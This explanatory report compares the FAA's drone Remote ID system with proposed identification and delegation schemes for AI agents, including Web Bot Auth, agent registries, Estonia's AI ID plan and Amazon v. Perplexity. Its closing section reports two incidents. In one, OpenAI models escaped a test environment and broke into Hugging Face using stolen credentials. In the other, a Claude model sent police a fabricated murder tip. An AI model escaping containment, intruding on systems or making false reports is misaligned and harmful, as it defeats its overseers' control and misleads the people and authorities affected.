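The receivers did reveal some apparent rule-breaking. Daleo's *Drone ‘Hot Spots’ May Create Elevated Risk for Midair Collisions* reports that the researchers found a "sizable number" of pilots flying above the general 400-foot limit. Near airports, the flights they detected did not fully match the approvals that pilots had obtained through LAANC. Some pilots may have been flying without permission, while others may have had a different kind of FAA authorisation, which the researchers could not check.

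A follow-on project, A83, has collected much more data, using 166 sensors at 64 locations and covering flights up to November 2025, according to DroneXL (2026). Unmanned Airspace reports that 5.3% of operations in A83 were above 500 feet, the altitude at which routine crewed traffic begins. The rule allows a 150-foot error, so a reading slightly over the 400-foot limit is weak evidence against an individual pilot, though a reading well above the limit is stronger evidence.

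DroneXL also reports that 58% of flights in areas covered by the FAA's facility maps went above the altitude shown. These maps show the maximum altitude the FAA will approve near airports without further safety analysis. Pilots can get permission to fly higher, so some of these flights may have been legal, but a share this high suggests that many pilots ignore the maps or do not know about them. ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic (A83_A11L.UAS.122)* describes the results as preliminary and mentions problems with data quality.

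A83 offers some support for the FAA's choice of a short-range broadcast, since more than 92% of operations took place within half a nautical mile of the operator.

Neither study can show what share of drones comply, because a Remote ID receiver cannot detect a drone that does not transmit. People who intend to break the rules have a reason to switch off the signal, so both studies probably undercount illegal flights. The same problem affects A83's finding that DJI made more than 96% of the drones detected, since brands with missing or faulty signals are less likely to appear. DJI drones may be undercounted too. The Mini 4 Pro was the most common model, at 19%, but the receivers would have missed any that flew with a standard battery and did not transmit. Measuring compliance would require another kind of sensor that also detects drones that are not transmitting. Radar is one option, but it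 has difficulty detecting small, slow drones near the ground.

### What police could do with a signal

GAO's 2024 audit found that the state, local and tribal police it contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. The FAA had given them guides and videos on running their own drone programmes and responding to drone incidents, but nothing on Remote ID. One local agency thought the signals could help it but did not know how to use them. GAO's sample was small and not designed to represent police nationally, although every police agency it interviewed raised the same problem with access to owners' names.

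To find the name behind an identifier, an officer had to contact one of the FAA's law enforcement assistance agents. In January 2024, there were 25 of them for the whole country, and they also worked on drug smuggling and other aviation crimes. They typically replied within 48 hours. Wallace and colleagues found that drone flights typically lasted less than 35 minutes, so the pilot would usually be gone long before the agent replied. All seven police agencies that GAO interviewed said this process would significantly delay their response. One large city's police department had expected to search the register itself once the operators' deadline passed.

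In September 2023, the FAA removed a legal obstacle by amending its privacy notice so that it could share owners' details for police investigations. But police still had no quick way to get those details.

GAO made four recommendations, three to the FAA and one to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). By mid-2026, GAO had closed two of them.

| Recommendation | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| FAA: develop resources to help police use Remote ID | Closed, after the FAA briefed police on a lookup tool |
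| FAA: plan and schedule its lookup system | Closed, after the FAA built DiSCVR |
| DHS: plan and schedule a Remote ID app for police | Open; DHS had expected to finish in August 2025 |
| FAA: find a way to provide real-time, networked data on drones | Open; the FAA points to its forthcoming BVLOS rule |

GAO closed the first recommendation based on slides from a single conference presentation in Virginia in March 2026, which is fairly thin evidence. The last recommendation concerns traffic management more than policing. Commercial operators had told GAO that a local broadcast could not supply the live data that advanced operations need, and companies were reluctant, they said, to build a network system alongside it.

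DiSCVR, the new lookup tool, searches the FAA's records of drone registrations and flight permissions. An officer can enter a serial number from a Remote ID broadcast, or a registration number from the drone itself, and get the registered owner's details if there is a match. Zoldi reports in *DiSCVR* that the Transportation Security Administration, which protects airports, had made about 10,000 queries by March 2026. The agency said checks that used to take hours or days now took minutes to hours. Zoldi drew on presentations at a public safety conference, where officials had reason to present the tool favorably. Nobody appears to have measured its speed independently.

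Most police still cannot use DiSCVR directly. They have to go through an FAA agent or a fusion centre, an office where federal and local agencies share intelligence. In March 2026, the tool was active at 25 of the country's 78 fusion centres. To get its own access, an agency needs a sponsor within DHS and the department's approval. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, chose not to take part and has no direct access to the FAA's drone records.

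DiSCVR does not receive Remote ID signals, so police still need a phone or sensor near the drone. On its page about the tool, the FAA says the main benefit is ruling out drones that need no further investigation. It also warns that a search with no result does not prove a flight is illegal, since some drones do not need to be registered.

### Tracing operators in practice

In the clearest success on record, campus police used DiSCVR to get the details of the operator of a suspicious drone over a university. According to Zoldi, they phoned him at home, confirmed that he had FAA approval for a mapping flight, and closed the case without sending anyone out.

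During the wave of reported drone sightings in New Jersey in late 2024, local police still had no access to the FAA's lookup system, months after Remote ID became compulsory, according to Fox News' *Mystery drones could be identified faster using new detection tool*. A lookup could have helped them rule out registered drones that were broadcasting, but it would not have explained other sightings.

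Remote ID did not prevent a collision during the Los Angeles wildfires. On January 9, 2025, a man launched a drone from the top of a car park in Santa Monica to look at the fire damage. According to the Justice Department, he flew it more than 1.5 miles and lost sight of it. The drone then hit a firefighting plane carrying two people and made a hole in the wing. Three days later, the FBI was trying to reconstruct the drone, according to KABC's *FBI working to piece together drone that damaged super scooper* (2025). The man later agreed to plead guilty, but it is unclear whether Remote ID helped investigators find him.

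After the collision, the FBI and local agencies formed a team to stop other drones near the fires. The Forest Service reports that the team's system detected a drone as soon as someone switched it on and showed the operator's location. Officers then went to find the operator, and in one day they made 49 detections and intercepts. The FAA hoped Remote ID would allow this kind of response, but the system may have relied on other signals, such as the radio link between a drone and its controller.

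The same uncertainty applies to the 2026 World Cup. Authorities had seized more than 500 drones by early July, according to Scripps News' *Drone crackdown* (2026). But police at major events can use other detection equipment alongside DiSCVR, so the total does not show how many of those drones Remote ID helped them find.

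## How do AI agents identify themselves today?

Most AI agents give websites no identification that the sites can verify. Some sign their requests with a cryptographic key, which lets a site recognise the same operator across visits. The signature does not show whom the agent is acting for or what that person allowed it to do, so researchers and standards bodies are working on separate credentials for that. No law appears to require agents to identify themselves to websites. In August 2026, a US appeals court overturned an order against a shopping agent whose maker had refused to identify it to Amazon.

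### What a website can learn about a visitor

Suppose someone asks an agent to buy a kettle from an online shop. When the agent requests a page, the shop's server receives the IP address the request came from and a user-agent string, a line of text the visiting program sends to identify itself. If the agent is using the customer's account, the request also includes a login cookie, a small piece of data the shop issued when the customer signed in.

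The user-agent string is only a claim, because any program can send any string. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that agents also have an honest reason to give the name of an ordinary browser. An agent may work through Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, and need sites to treat it as Chromium so that pages display properly. The string then has to both describe the browser and identify the agent.

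An IP address is harder to fake, but it identifies a network connection, not the program using it. Many agents run on rented cloud servers. The cloud company publishes the addresses it owns, and the agent's operator may publish the ones it rents, but little ties those addresses to the operator. Buying a dedicated block of addresses is slow and expensive, and the block may come with a bad reputation from its previous users. An agent running on the customer's laptop shares an address with every other device in the house.

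A shop can tell from a login cookie which account is in use, but not whether the customer or a program is clicking. The cookie also gives an agent roughly the same powers as the customer, so an agent sent to buy a kettle could read old orders or change the delivery address.

Operators could instead agree on a secret password with each site. Meunier and Major reject this for all but a few partnerships, because an agent may visit any site on the web and its operator would have to make a separate arrangement with each one. If a password leaked, the operator would have to contact all of them again to replace it.

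### How an agent signs a web request

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets a site check an agent's identity without any prior arrangement. It builds on RFC 9421, a general method for signing web requests. Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google are writing it for the IETF, which also developed the DRIP signatures for drones. A working group adopted the proposal as an official draft on September 1, 2026, according to the IETF's document history for *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), so the details may still change.

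A signed visit to the kettle shop would work as follows:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a file, called a key directory, at a reserved address on its own website.
2. To request a page, the agent assembles a short text. This contains the shop's domain name, the address of the key directory, a fingerprint of the public key, and the times when the signature was created and will expire. In Meunier and Major's example, these times are just over three hours apart.
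3. The agent signs the text with the private key. It sends the request with three extra headers, which are lines of information that accompany a web request. They contain the signature, a list of what it covers, and the address of the key directory.
4. The shop downloads the key directory over an encrypted connection and finds the key that matches the fingerprint. It saves a copy for later requests.
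5. The shop rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature against the public key. If the signature is valid and has not expired, the shop can attribute the request to that key directory.
6. The shop applies its own rules. It might let the agent through, limit how many pages it can request, or block it.

The shop can do the check itself or leave it to a company that handles its traffic. Until one of them has done it, the directory address in the request is no better evidence of identity than a user-agent string, and Meunier and Major forbid sites from basing any rules on it.

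A check may also be inconclusive, for example if the key directory is offline. Meunier and Major call such a request "unverified" and want sites to distinguish it from one with an invalid signature, because a failed download is not evidence of fraud.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a key from a particular directory signed the message. This is enough for many purposes. For example, a shop can stop one operator's agents from overloading its server by recognising them when they come back, without knowing who the operator is.

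The signature does not prove who runs the agent, that the agent is harmless, or that anyone authorised the purchase. An operator that has ruined its reputation can abandon its directory and set up another. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because they designed the system for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

If the key directory is at the reserved address, the domain's owner vouches for the keys. Operators may also publish keys elsewhere on a site, but on a shared hosting platform this might only show that a customer uploaded a file.

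Someone who copies a signed request may be able to reuse the signature. In the example above, the signature covers the shop's name but not the page or the action, so until it expires it would be valid for any request to that shop, but not to other shops. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so the main risk comes from companies that handle the request on its way. Meunier and Major advise, but do not require, agents that want more protection to also sign the page address and the type of request. Protecting the contents of a form, such as the number of kettles, requires a further header. They recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours, a limit far longer than the roughly two minutes suggested for drones under DRIP.

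Web Bot Auth has no way to cancel a stolen key immediately. The operator can remove the key from the directory, but sites will keep accepting it until their saved copies of the directory expire. Meunier and Major's example directory allows sites to keep a copy for a day, so a thief could use the key for up to a day after the operator removes it.

Most web requests carry no signature. Sites can treat these requests however they like, but Meunier and Major warn that sites can't tell from a missing signature who sent the request, which may have come from a person, an old program or an agent trying to hide. The FAA took nearly the opposite view of drones, arguing that one without a Remote ID signal would stand out.

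Web Bot Auth also does not identify the principal behind the agent. Meunier and Major advise against linking a key to an individual, because websites could use it to track that person. They suggest that keys represent a company, a role or an automated service. This protects customers' privacy, but if one customer of an agent company misuses the company's agent, a shop cannot tell from the signature alone which customer was responsible.

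### How a principal can delegate limited powers

A shop that wants to know who sent an agent, and what the agent may do, needs proof of delegated authorisation. This proof is usually a token, a piece of data the agent sends with its requests. The most common system, OAuth, already lets people connect a calendar app to their email account without giving the app their password.

To let an agent use an account at the kettle shop, the customer would sign in on the shop's own page and approve a list of permissions, such as viewing products and placing orders up to £50. The shop would then give the agent a token limited to those permissions and refuse any request beyond them. The customer could cancel the token later without changing their password.

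An ordinary OAuth token identifies an app and an account, but it was not designed to describe an agent acting with some independence. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes adding credentials that do this to OAuth and related login standards. One token identifies the user, another describes the agent, and a third records that the user has authorised that agent and within what limits. A relying party (the site or service deciding whether to trust the agent) could then distinguish the agent's actions from the user's and trace them to both the agent and the user.

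In *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), the OpenID Foundation, which maintains some of those login standards, concluded that they work well when an agent uses tools within one organisation, but have gaps when agents cross between organisations or pass work to other agents. It also objected to agents posing as their users, because the records would then not show who did what.

Meunier and Major give an example of how hard it is to follow a chain of agents. Alice's agent asks a remote browser run by another company to fetch a page. The agent and the browser both sign the request, and the browser's signature also covers the agent's. The site can verify that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but it cannot tell whether Alice's agent authorised the browser to act for it. Web Bot Auth leaves delegation to other standards.

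Even a perfect token proves only that the principal granted a power, which the agent may still use badly. The token remains valid if the agent misunderstands the request and orders a £45 toaster, or if a malicious web page tricks the agent. A stolen token also remains valid if it works for whoever holds it. Payment companies are working on signed mandates that record what a buyer agreed to, which would settle some of these disputes. A token can also be only as narrow as the options a site offers. If a shop offers only full account access, the customer gains little except the ability to cancel that access.

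### Registries and agent cards

A signature gives a site a web address, but the site may still have no information about the operator. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose that operators publish a standard description, or card, alongside their keys. The card would state who the agent is, what it is for, how many requests to expect from it, and which keys it uses. The internet's central registry of technical codes would keep the list of permitted fields, so every site could read the cards the same way. Guerreiro and Meunier work at Cloudflare, and Kirazci works at Amazon.

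A registry in this scheme is a list of addresses, and each site gets the keys from the operators. Whoever compiles the list can therefore leave out an operator but cannot replace a real key with a false one. The draft is informational, so it would not become a formal standard even if the IETF published it.

Operators write their own cards, so a card proves very little. An operator collecting prices for a site's competitor could describe its agent as a shopping assistant. The site could check the card against the agent's behaviour and notice, for example, that an agent listed at one request a second was making fifty, but the scheme provides no way to confirm the operator's legal name or address.

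The registry that Hadfield and colleagues want would go further by linking an agent to a responsible person. Someone would have to check applicants' identities and keep the records up to date. Neither Web Bot Auth nor the agent card assigns that job to anyone.

### How many agents identify themselves

Few agents identify themselves in a way that sites can verify. Arkose Labs found verified identification in very few of the legitimate agent sessions it saw. However, its customers use it to guard sensitive steps such as logins and payments, so the share may differ elsewhere on the web.

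The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey of 30 widely used agents, similarly found from the companies' own documents that most of the agents did not disclose by default that they were AI, and that some had features that made their traffic look like a person's. The researchers found only one agent that signed its requests, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Employees of Cloudflare, Google and Amazon are helping to write the standards for signing. Other companies' agents may have started signing since the survey, but there appears to be no public count of those that do.

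Where an agent runs may explain part of the gap. A company can keep its private key safe on its own servers and sign every request that leaves them. If the agent runs in a browser on the customer's computer, the company has to either put a key there, where someone could copy it, or send each request to its servers for signing.

Adoption could rise quickly, because Meta and OpenAI send most of the agent requests that HUMAN Security sees. But operators also have a reason not to label their agents, since a label that helps some sites admit an agent makes it easy for others to block it.

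### NIST and Estonia

In the United States, work on agent identity is at an early stage and voluntary. In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, released a draft paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It outlines a project to adapt the systems organisations already use to manage their employees' identities and access for use with AI agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, NIST wanted advice on how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that can enter their systems and act with limited supervision.

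The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a conference talk in November on NIST's next steps. Galluzzo co-wrote the paper. NIST's project concentrates on agents inside an organisation, which can decide which agents to register and what they may do. The kettle shop has a harder problem because it has no such control over visiting agents.

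Estonia plans to link agents to their principals through the state. Residents already use a national digital identity to sign documents and use public services. On June 17, 2026, Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a plan for "AI ID codes". The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) describes the codes as a way to give an agent limited powers to act for a person, company or organisation. For example, a user could let an agent view data but not change it, or make payments only up to a certain amount. Without such limits, people may have to give an AI assistant access to all their data and services.

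In the personal essay *Built for Delegation*, Ilves (2026), a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, describes Estonia's plan for bots as a modest extension of the system through which Estonians already authorise others to act for them. Ilves rejects some newspapers' reports that the plan would grant bots legal rights.

The plan shrank over the following months, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which summarises reporting by ERR, Estonia's public broadcaster. The government first intended to let people and companies register several agents each. Under the October draft of the law, only individuals could register, with one agent each, and the government would see how that worked before going further. A shared register would link each code to a person, so the authorities could check on whose behalf an agent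 was acting. The economy minister, Liina Vahtras, said the codes would not give agents identities of their own.

Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism, calling the draft incomplete and contradictory and warning that it could be dangerous if adopted unchanged. Arne Ansper, its development manager, argued that registering an agent does not make it secure. An agent would also need to prove its identity and sign documents as securely as a person can with a national ID card. If people gave broad powers to agents with weaker protection, the whole system would become less secure.

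Ansper's objection is serious, because a code in a register shows that a person has an agent but not that the program presenting the code is that agent. By the October deadline, no ministry or other government body except the State Chancellery had approved the draft. Teige (2026) reports in *Estonia's Code for AI* that the cabinet nevertheless approved a bill on November 12. The bill would amend the Public Information Act, so it needs a vote in parliament.

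Estonia's Information System Authority is working on some of the missing parts. Its *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a project to prepare rules and technical foundations for public services that deal with agents, including ways to verify an agent's authority and trace its actions.

Neither NIST's paper nor Estonia's bill, as reported, would require every agent to identify itself to every website. The closest existing laws protect people who might mistake software for a human. The EU's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. California prohibits using a bot to deceive someone about whether it is human in order to sell them something or influence their vote. An agent that negotiated with a human seller by chat might fall under such laws, but one that fills in a checkout page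 is dealing with another computer.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Without a law, websites have tried to require identification through their own terms. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves, for example through a user-agent string, and limit them to the public parts of its site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with a built-in assistant. Customers can tell the assistant to sign in to their Amazon accounts and find and buy products.

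Before Perplexity released its Comet assistant, Amazon told the company that Perplexity's AI products would not have permission to use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to adopt a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon tried technical blocks and a formal demand to stop, then sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

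In March 2026, district court judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction to keep the assistant out while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused the order before it took effect.

On August 4, a panel of the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, which the judges read as a person, not a software tool. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that, in the court's view, the customer, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the CFAA.

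The judges acknowledged that they had "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for agents, as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. They distinguished two earlier cases involving Facebook because here the customers were reaching Amazon through their own computers. The result might therefore differ for an agent that runs on its maker's servers or acts with less direction from the user. The law firm ZwillGen expects an agent's technical design to matter in future cases.

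The court did not decide whether an agent has to declare itself. Once it had settled who accessed Amazon's computers, it did not need to consider whether Perplexity lacked authorisation or whether Amazon had suffered the $5,000 loss that the CFAA requires. It was also reviewing only a temporary order, early in the case. But for now, Amazon has lost its quickest way to force Perplexity to label the assistant.

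On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, according to Yona on the legal site FindLaw. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* reports Amazon's argument that the ruling weakened website owners' power to set the terms on which AI agents enter their secure systems. The court refused on September 10, according to a timeline in Everything-PR's *Amazon v. Perplexity Ninth Circuit Oral Arguments June 11 2026*, although this step is less well documented than the others. The lawsuit has gone back to the district court.

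## Which lessons from Remote ID apply to agent IDs?

The part of Remote ID most worth copying for AI agents is the split between an identifier everyone can see and a name only the authorities can look up. The duty on manufacturers carries over to agents that companies run on their own servers, but not to agents that people run themselves. Live location has no useful equivalent online. Websites can turn away an agent that does not identify itself, a power aviation regulators lack. Even so, IDs would probably have done little about the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, since an intruder has no reason to show one.

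### What researchers have proposed

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's chat session. Sessions that use the same model can behave differently, perhaps because the users gave different instructions or an attacker has hijacked one of them. The ID would contain a unique identifier and any information that might help others decide how to deal with the agent, such as documentation of the model, a record of past incidents, and the IDs of related agents.

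Such an ID has to resist three kinds of fraud. Someone might alter it in transit, forge one in another company's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections prevent alteration, and digital signatures expose forgeries. Detecting a genuine ID on the wrong agent also requires a cryptographic link between the ID and what the agent sends. A plain Remote ID broadcast has none of these protections.

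The information in a genuine ID is only as reliable as whoever supplied it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of TrustArc (formerly TRUSTe), which certified websites' privacy policies. The company often did none of the checks it claimed to do, and there is evidence that certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones. An agent registry that checks its entries carelessly could likewise attract untrustworthy operators, who have the most to gain from looking respectable.

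In the same 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues distinguish the ID from identity binding, which means checking who a person or company is and linking them to an agent or its actions. The public doesn't need to see the name, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when necessary, much as internet providers share customers' details in criminal investigations.

Hadfield and colleagues published a more concrete design in August 2026, after a two-day workshop for 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies, regulators and industry. It would work as follows:

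1. The agent registers with a third-party registry, which links it to its principal.
2. The agent receives a pairwise pseudonymous identifier, which does not reveal the principal's name. In existing login systems, "pairwise" means that each site gets a different identifier for the same user, so sites can't use it to match their records.
3. Each site the agent visits decides how much to check. It can ignore the identifier, confirm that it exists, or ask the registry for parts of the agent's profile, such as which models the agent uses and what its principal authorised.
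4. If the agent causes harm, the injured party can use legal process to obtain the principal's name. Until then, a neutral third party could hold the name in escrow.

Hadfield and colleagues think industry could start on agent IDs without a new law or government agency, by building on existing and proposed standards. *AICID* (2026) describes a prototype registry for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers, which suggests that the technology can be simple. Each system gets a permanent number and a public profile page, and its record lists the model, the version and the human operator. Naming the operator makes sense in science, where researchers sign their work, but few people would want to be named as the operator of an agent that buys their medicine.

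### Comparing the features

| Feature | Remote ID | Agent ID | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Serial number or session ID for one drone | Could cover a company, a customer's agent or a single session | Yes, once someone decides what it refers to |
| Link to a responsible party | Registration record names the owner | Registry would link the agent to its principal | Yes, if the registry checks identities |
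| Live location | Positions of the drone and its operator | No useful equivalent | No; sites need a contact who can stop the agent |
| Duty on manufacturers | New drones must not take off unless they are broadcasting | Companies could sign every request from their servers | Only for agents that companies host |
| Exemptions for home-built machines | Add-on module, or flights within an approved site | Free signing tools, or limited access without an ID | Partly |
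| Restricted lookup | Public sees a number; authorities can find the name | Legal process would reveal the principal | Yes, if lookups are fast |
| Enforcement | FAA can fine operators afterwards | Sites can block or slow agents immediately | Agents are easier to refuse but harder to recognise |

A drone's serial number refers to one physical object, but someone has to choose what an agent's identifier covers. If one identifier covers all of a company's agents, a site can't block a single badly behaved agent without blocking every customer of that company. If the identifier covers only one session, the site can block that session, but the same user can come back in a new one. In 2024, Chan and colleagues suggested an identifier with two parts, one for the AI system and one for the session, which would let a site act at either level. Neither part identifies a repeat offender, so a site would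 also need some stable link to the user.

Remote ID separates registration from identification, so police can receive a drone's signal and find no matching record. Hadfield and colleagues' scheme avoids this problem by requiring an agent to be tied to a principal before it can get an identifier. The registry still has to check that the principal is real. It may also need to list more than one party, since an employee who uses an agent, the managers who review its work and the company that employs them could all share responsibility.

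Live location matters for drones because it leads an officer to the person holding the controls. A shopkeeper dealing with an AI agent needs to reach somebody who can stop it, and the location of a server in a data centre doesn't help with that. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that malfunctions and starts spamming several websites. Each site reports the same ID to the company running the agent, which investigates and shuts it down. They admit that the company might not respond. Leaving location out of agent IDs would also avoid the complaint drone pilots made about Remote ID, that it leads angry strangers to them.

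The FAA's experience with lookups mainly shows that the systems behind an ID should work before the ID is required. The FAA allowed drones to broadcast session IDs before anyone could issue them, and it required broadcasts while police were still waiting up to two days for an owner's name. Anyone who plans to require agent IDs should first set up the registry, decide who can query it, and test how quickly it returns results.

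### A website can refuse an agent

A drone that sends no Remote ID signal can still fly over a stadium. The FAA can punish the pilot later if it finds them. A website's owner is in a stronger position because every request has to pass through the site's server, which can reject it.

Drone owners got little from buying a Remote ID module beyond staying legal. Sites, however, could encourage agent IDs without any law. They could let agents with an ID skip CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that test whether a visitor is human, or limit how fast agents without one can make requests. They could also build what Chan and colleagues call an agent channel, a separate entrance for agents that is faster and simpler to use than the ordinary web page.

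HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, spread in a similar way, without a central authority to enforce it. Browsers began to warn people about sites that didn't use it, and a free service called Let's Encrypt automatically issued the certificates that sites needed. Agent IDs are harder to get started. Arkose Labs' figures suggest that a site that refused every unidentified agent today would turn away nearly all the legitimate ones and lose the money their customers would have spent. Agent operators also gain little from an ID that few sites recognise.

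A site also has to know that a visitor is an agent before it can ask for an agent's ID. A drone is easy to distinguish from a person, but an agent in an ordinary browser can look like the customer it works for. If a site refuses all visitors without an agent ID, it shuts out people, but letting them in also admits any agent that passes as human. CAPTCHAs are an unreliable way to tell agents from people, and Chan and colleagues were already treating them as a stopgap in 2024.

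ID requirements are most practical where a service expects only agents, such as on a channel reserved for agents. They are harder to apply to an API that also serves ordinary software, which has no agent ID. On the public web, they mostly benefit agents that are willing to identify themselves.

An agent refused by one shop can also just move on to the next. If it had to use the same identifier everywhere, shops could warn each other about it, but they could also track customers. Pairwise identifiers, which are different for each shop, prevent that tracking, so the registry would have to pass on any warnings. It would then have to decide which complaints to believe, which is a much bigger job than keeping a list.

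### Copies, forks and short-lived agents

An agent can exist as thousands of identical copies, split into versions that later behave differently, or merge with other agents. Hadfield and colleagues want an ID system that can track this lineage and work whether an agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

In 2024, Chan and colleagues worked out what a company that runs agents could do in several such cases:

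- If a user reopens a saved session, it keeps its old ID, because past incidents may still help explain its behaviour.
- If a user asks for a second answer and continues from both, the two branches get separate IDs that link back to the original.
- If a user combines several agents into a new one, the new agent gets its own ID, with links to its parts.
- If a user fine-tunes a model, which means training it further, the result counts as a different system and gets a new system identifier that links to the old one.

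Links between IDs matter most when agents create other agents. A fraudster might tell one agent to set up dozens of others, perhaps through different AI companies, to make scam phone calls. If each ID records which agent created it, police can trace one call back to the first agent and its user. But the user can prevent a link from being recorded by copying the text of an old session into a new one. A company could look for this by comparing what its users type, but Chan and colleagues consider such invasive checks appropriate only where the stakes are high.

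If someone copies an agent along with its private key, both copies produce valid signatures, and a site cannot tell them apart. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) argues that a key alone does not show who is operating an agent or whether its code has been altered. It describes a working prototype that ties the agent to its user with a biometric check and produces a cryptographic proof of which program ran.

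Proof that the code is unaltered is less useful for an agent than for ordinary software. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, an agent given the same instructions can take materially different actions each time. A site therefore cannot recognise an agent by its behaviour, or predict what it will do from knowing that its program is genuine. The survey reports that standards bodies mostly treat agents as workloads, meaning running programs that receive credentials from the system around them. Some newer credentials also name the agent's owner.

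Naming the owner seems the best way to handle copies of an agent. If the same owner is responsible for two forks, a registry doesn't need to settle whether they are the same agent. The session identifier can then be a detail for investigators, and software can issue it automatically, even to an agent that lasts less than a second.

Someone has to keep a record of an agent's ID after the agent has gone. This is easier with agents than with drones, because websites commonly log requests, while a Remote ID broadcast is lost unless a receiver is in range. A logged ID could still be useful months later, provided that the registry or the agent company has kept its own record of that ID.

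### Agents without a manufacturer

The FAA made manufacturers responsible for much of Remote ID, so that people who bought new drones would comply with little effort. This could also work for hosted agents, which run on an AI company's servers. If Meta and OpenAI alone signed their agents' requests by default, that could cover much of today's agent traffic.

An ID that developers build in by default would not cover agents that run on open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone can download them and run an agent at home or on a rented server. A developer could supply software that signs every request, but users can remove it or write their own, so nobody can enforce the default. Drone manufacturers have a milder version of this problem, since they cannot stop people from building their own drones.

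The FAA let owners of older and home-built drones either attach an add-on module or fly at an approved site, and both options have rough counterparts for agents. The module's counterpart would be a tool that creates an ID and attaches it to an agent someone runs at home. Chan and colleagues suggest modelling this tool on Let's Encrypt but leave the details to future work. The record of drone modules is discouraging, as Rupprecht Law's check of crop-spraying drones showed. A free, automatic tool would remove the cost and most of the effort, but only owners who wanted an ID would use it.

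Websites could let unidentified agents read public pages but not open accounts or send money, much as drones without Remote ID are allowed to fly at approved sites. This seems fairer than a ban, and it is easier to enforce because the site controls those functions. It would not stop someone from using an open-weight model to break in.

### Two incidents in July 2026

OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, from July 9 to July 13, 2026 (Fortune, 2026). On July 16, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion. The company did not know which model the attacker had used, or even whether it was a company's hosted model or an open-weight one. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the models were its own. They had escaped from a closed test environment during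 an internal evaluation, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

An ID would have made little difference in detecting the intrusion. Hugging Face's automated monitoring caught it from signs of compromise in the company's own systems, and the company would still need that monitoring even if honest agents carried IDs.

An ID might have helped with attribution, but only if the agents had presented one. Models in a closed test are not supposed to reach outside websites, so there would have been little reason to give them an ID for use there. OpenAI could perhaps have attached an identifier to all traffic leaving its network, but agents that escape by an unexpected route might avoid that too. OpenAI also reported that its models used stolen credentials. If they had used stolen agent IDs, those could have pointed investigators to an innocent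 company. Chan and colleagues had this danger in mind when they advised against treating an ID as conclusive evidence.

Hadfield and colleagues cite the breach as a reason to build an ID system. They note that OpenAI could eventually be identified, but that a malicious operator might cover its tracks, or an agent with no human principal might run on poorly monitored servers. They are right that such attacks would be harder to trace, but the agents they describe are also the least likely to register. Requiring AI companies to search their own records promptly when someone reports an attack by an unknown agent might shorten the five-day gap more than an ID system would.

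In the other incident, the agent was not hiding. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists this as one of several cases in which Claude models did things they should not have done on real websites. The company judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact.

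Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website gave none, and it left the name and contact fields empty.

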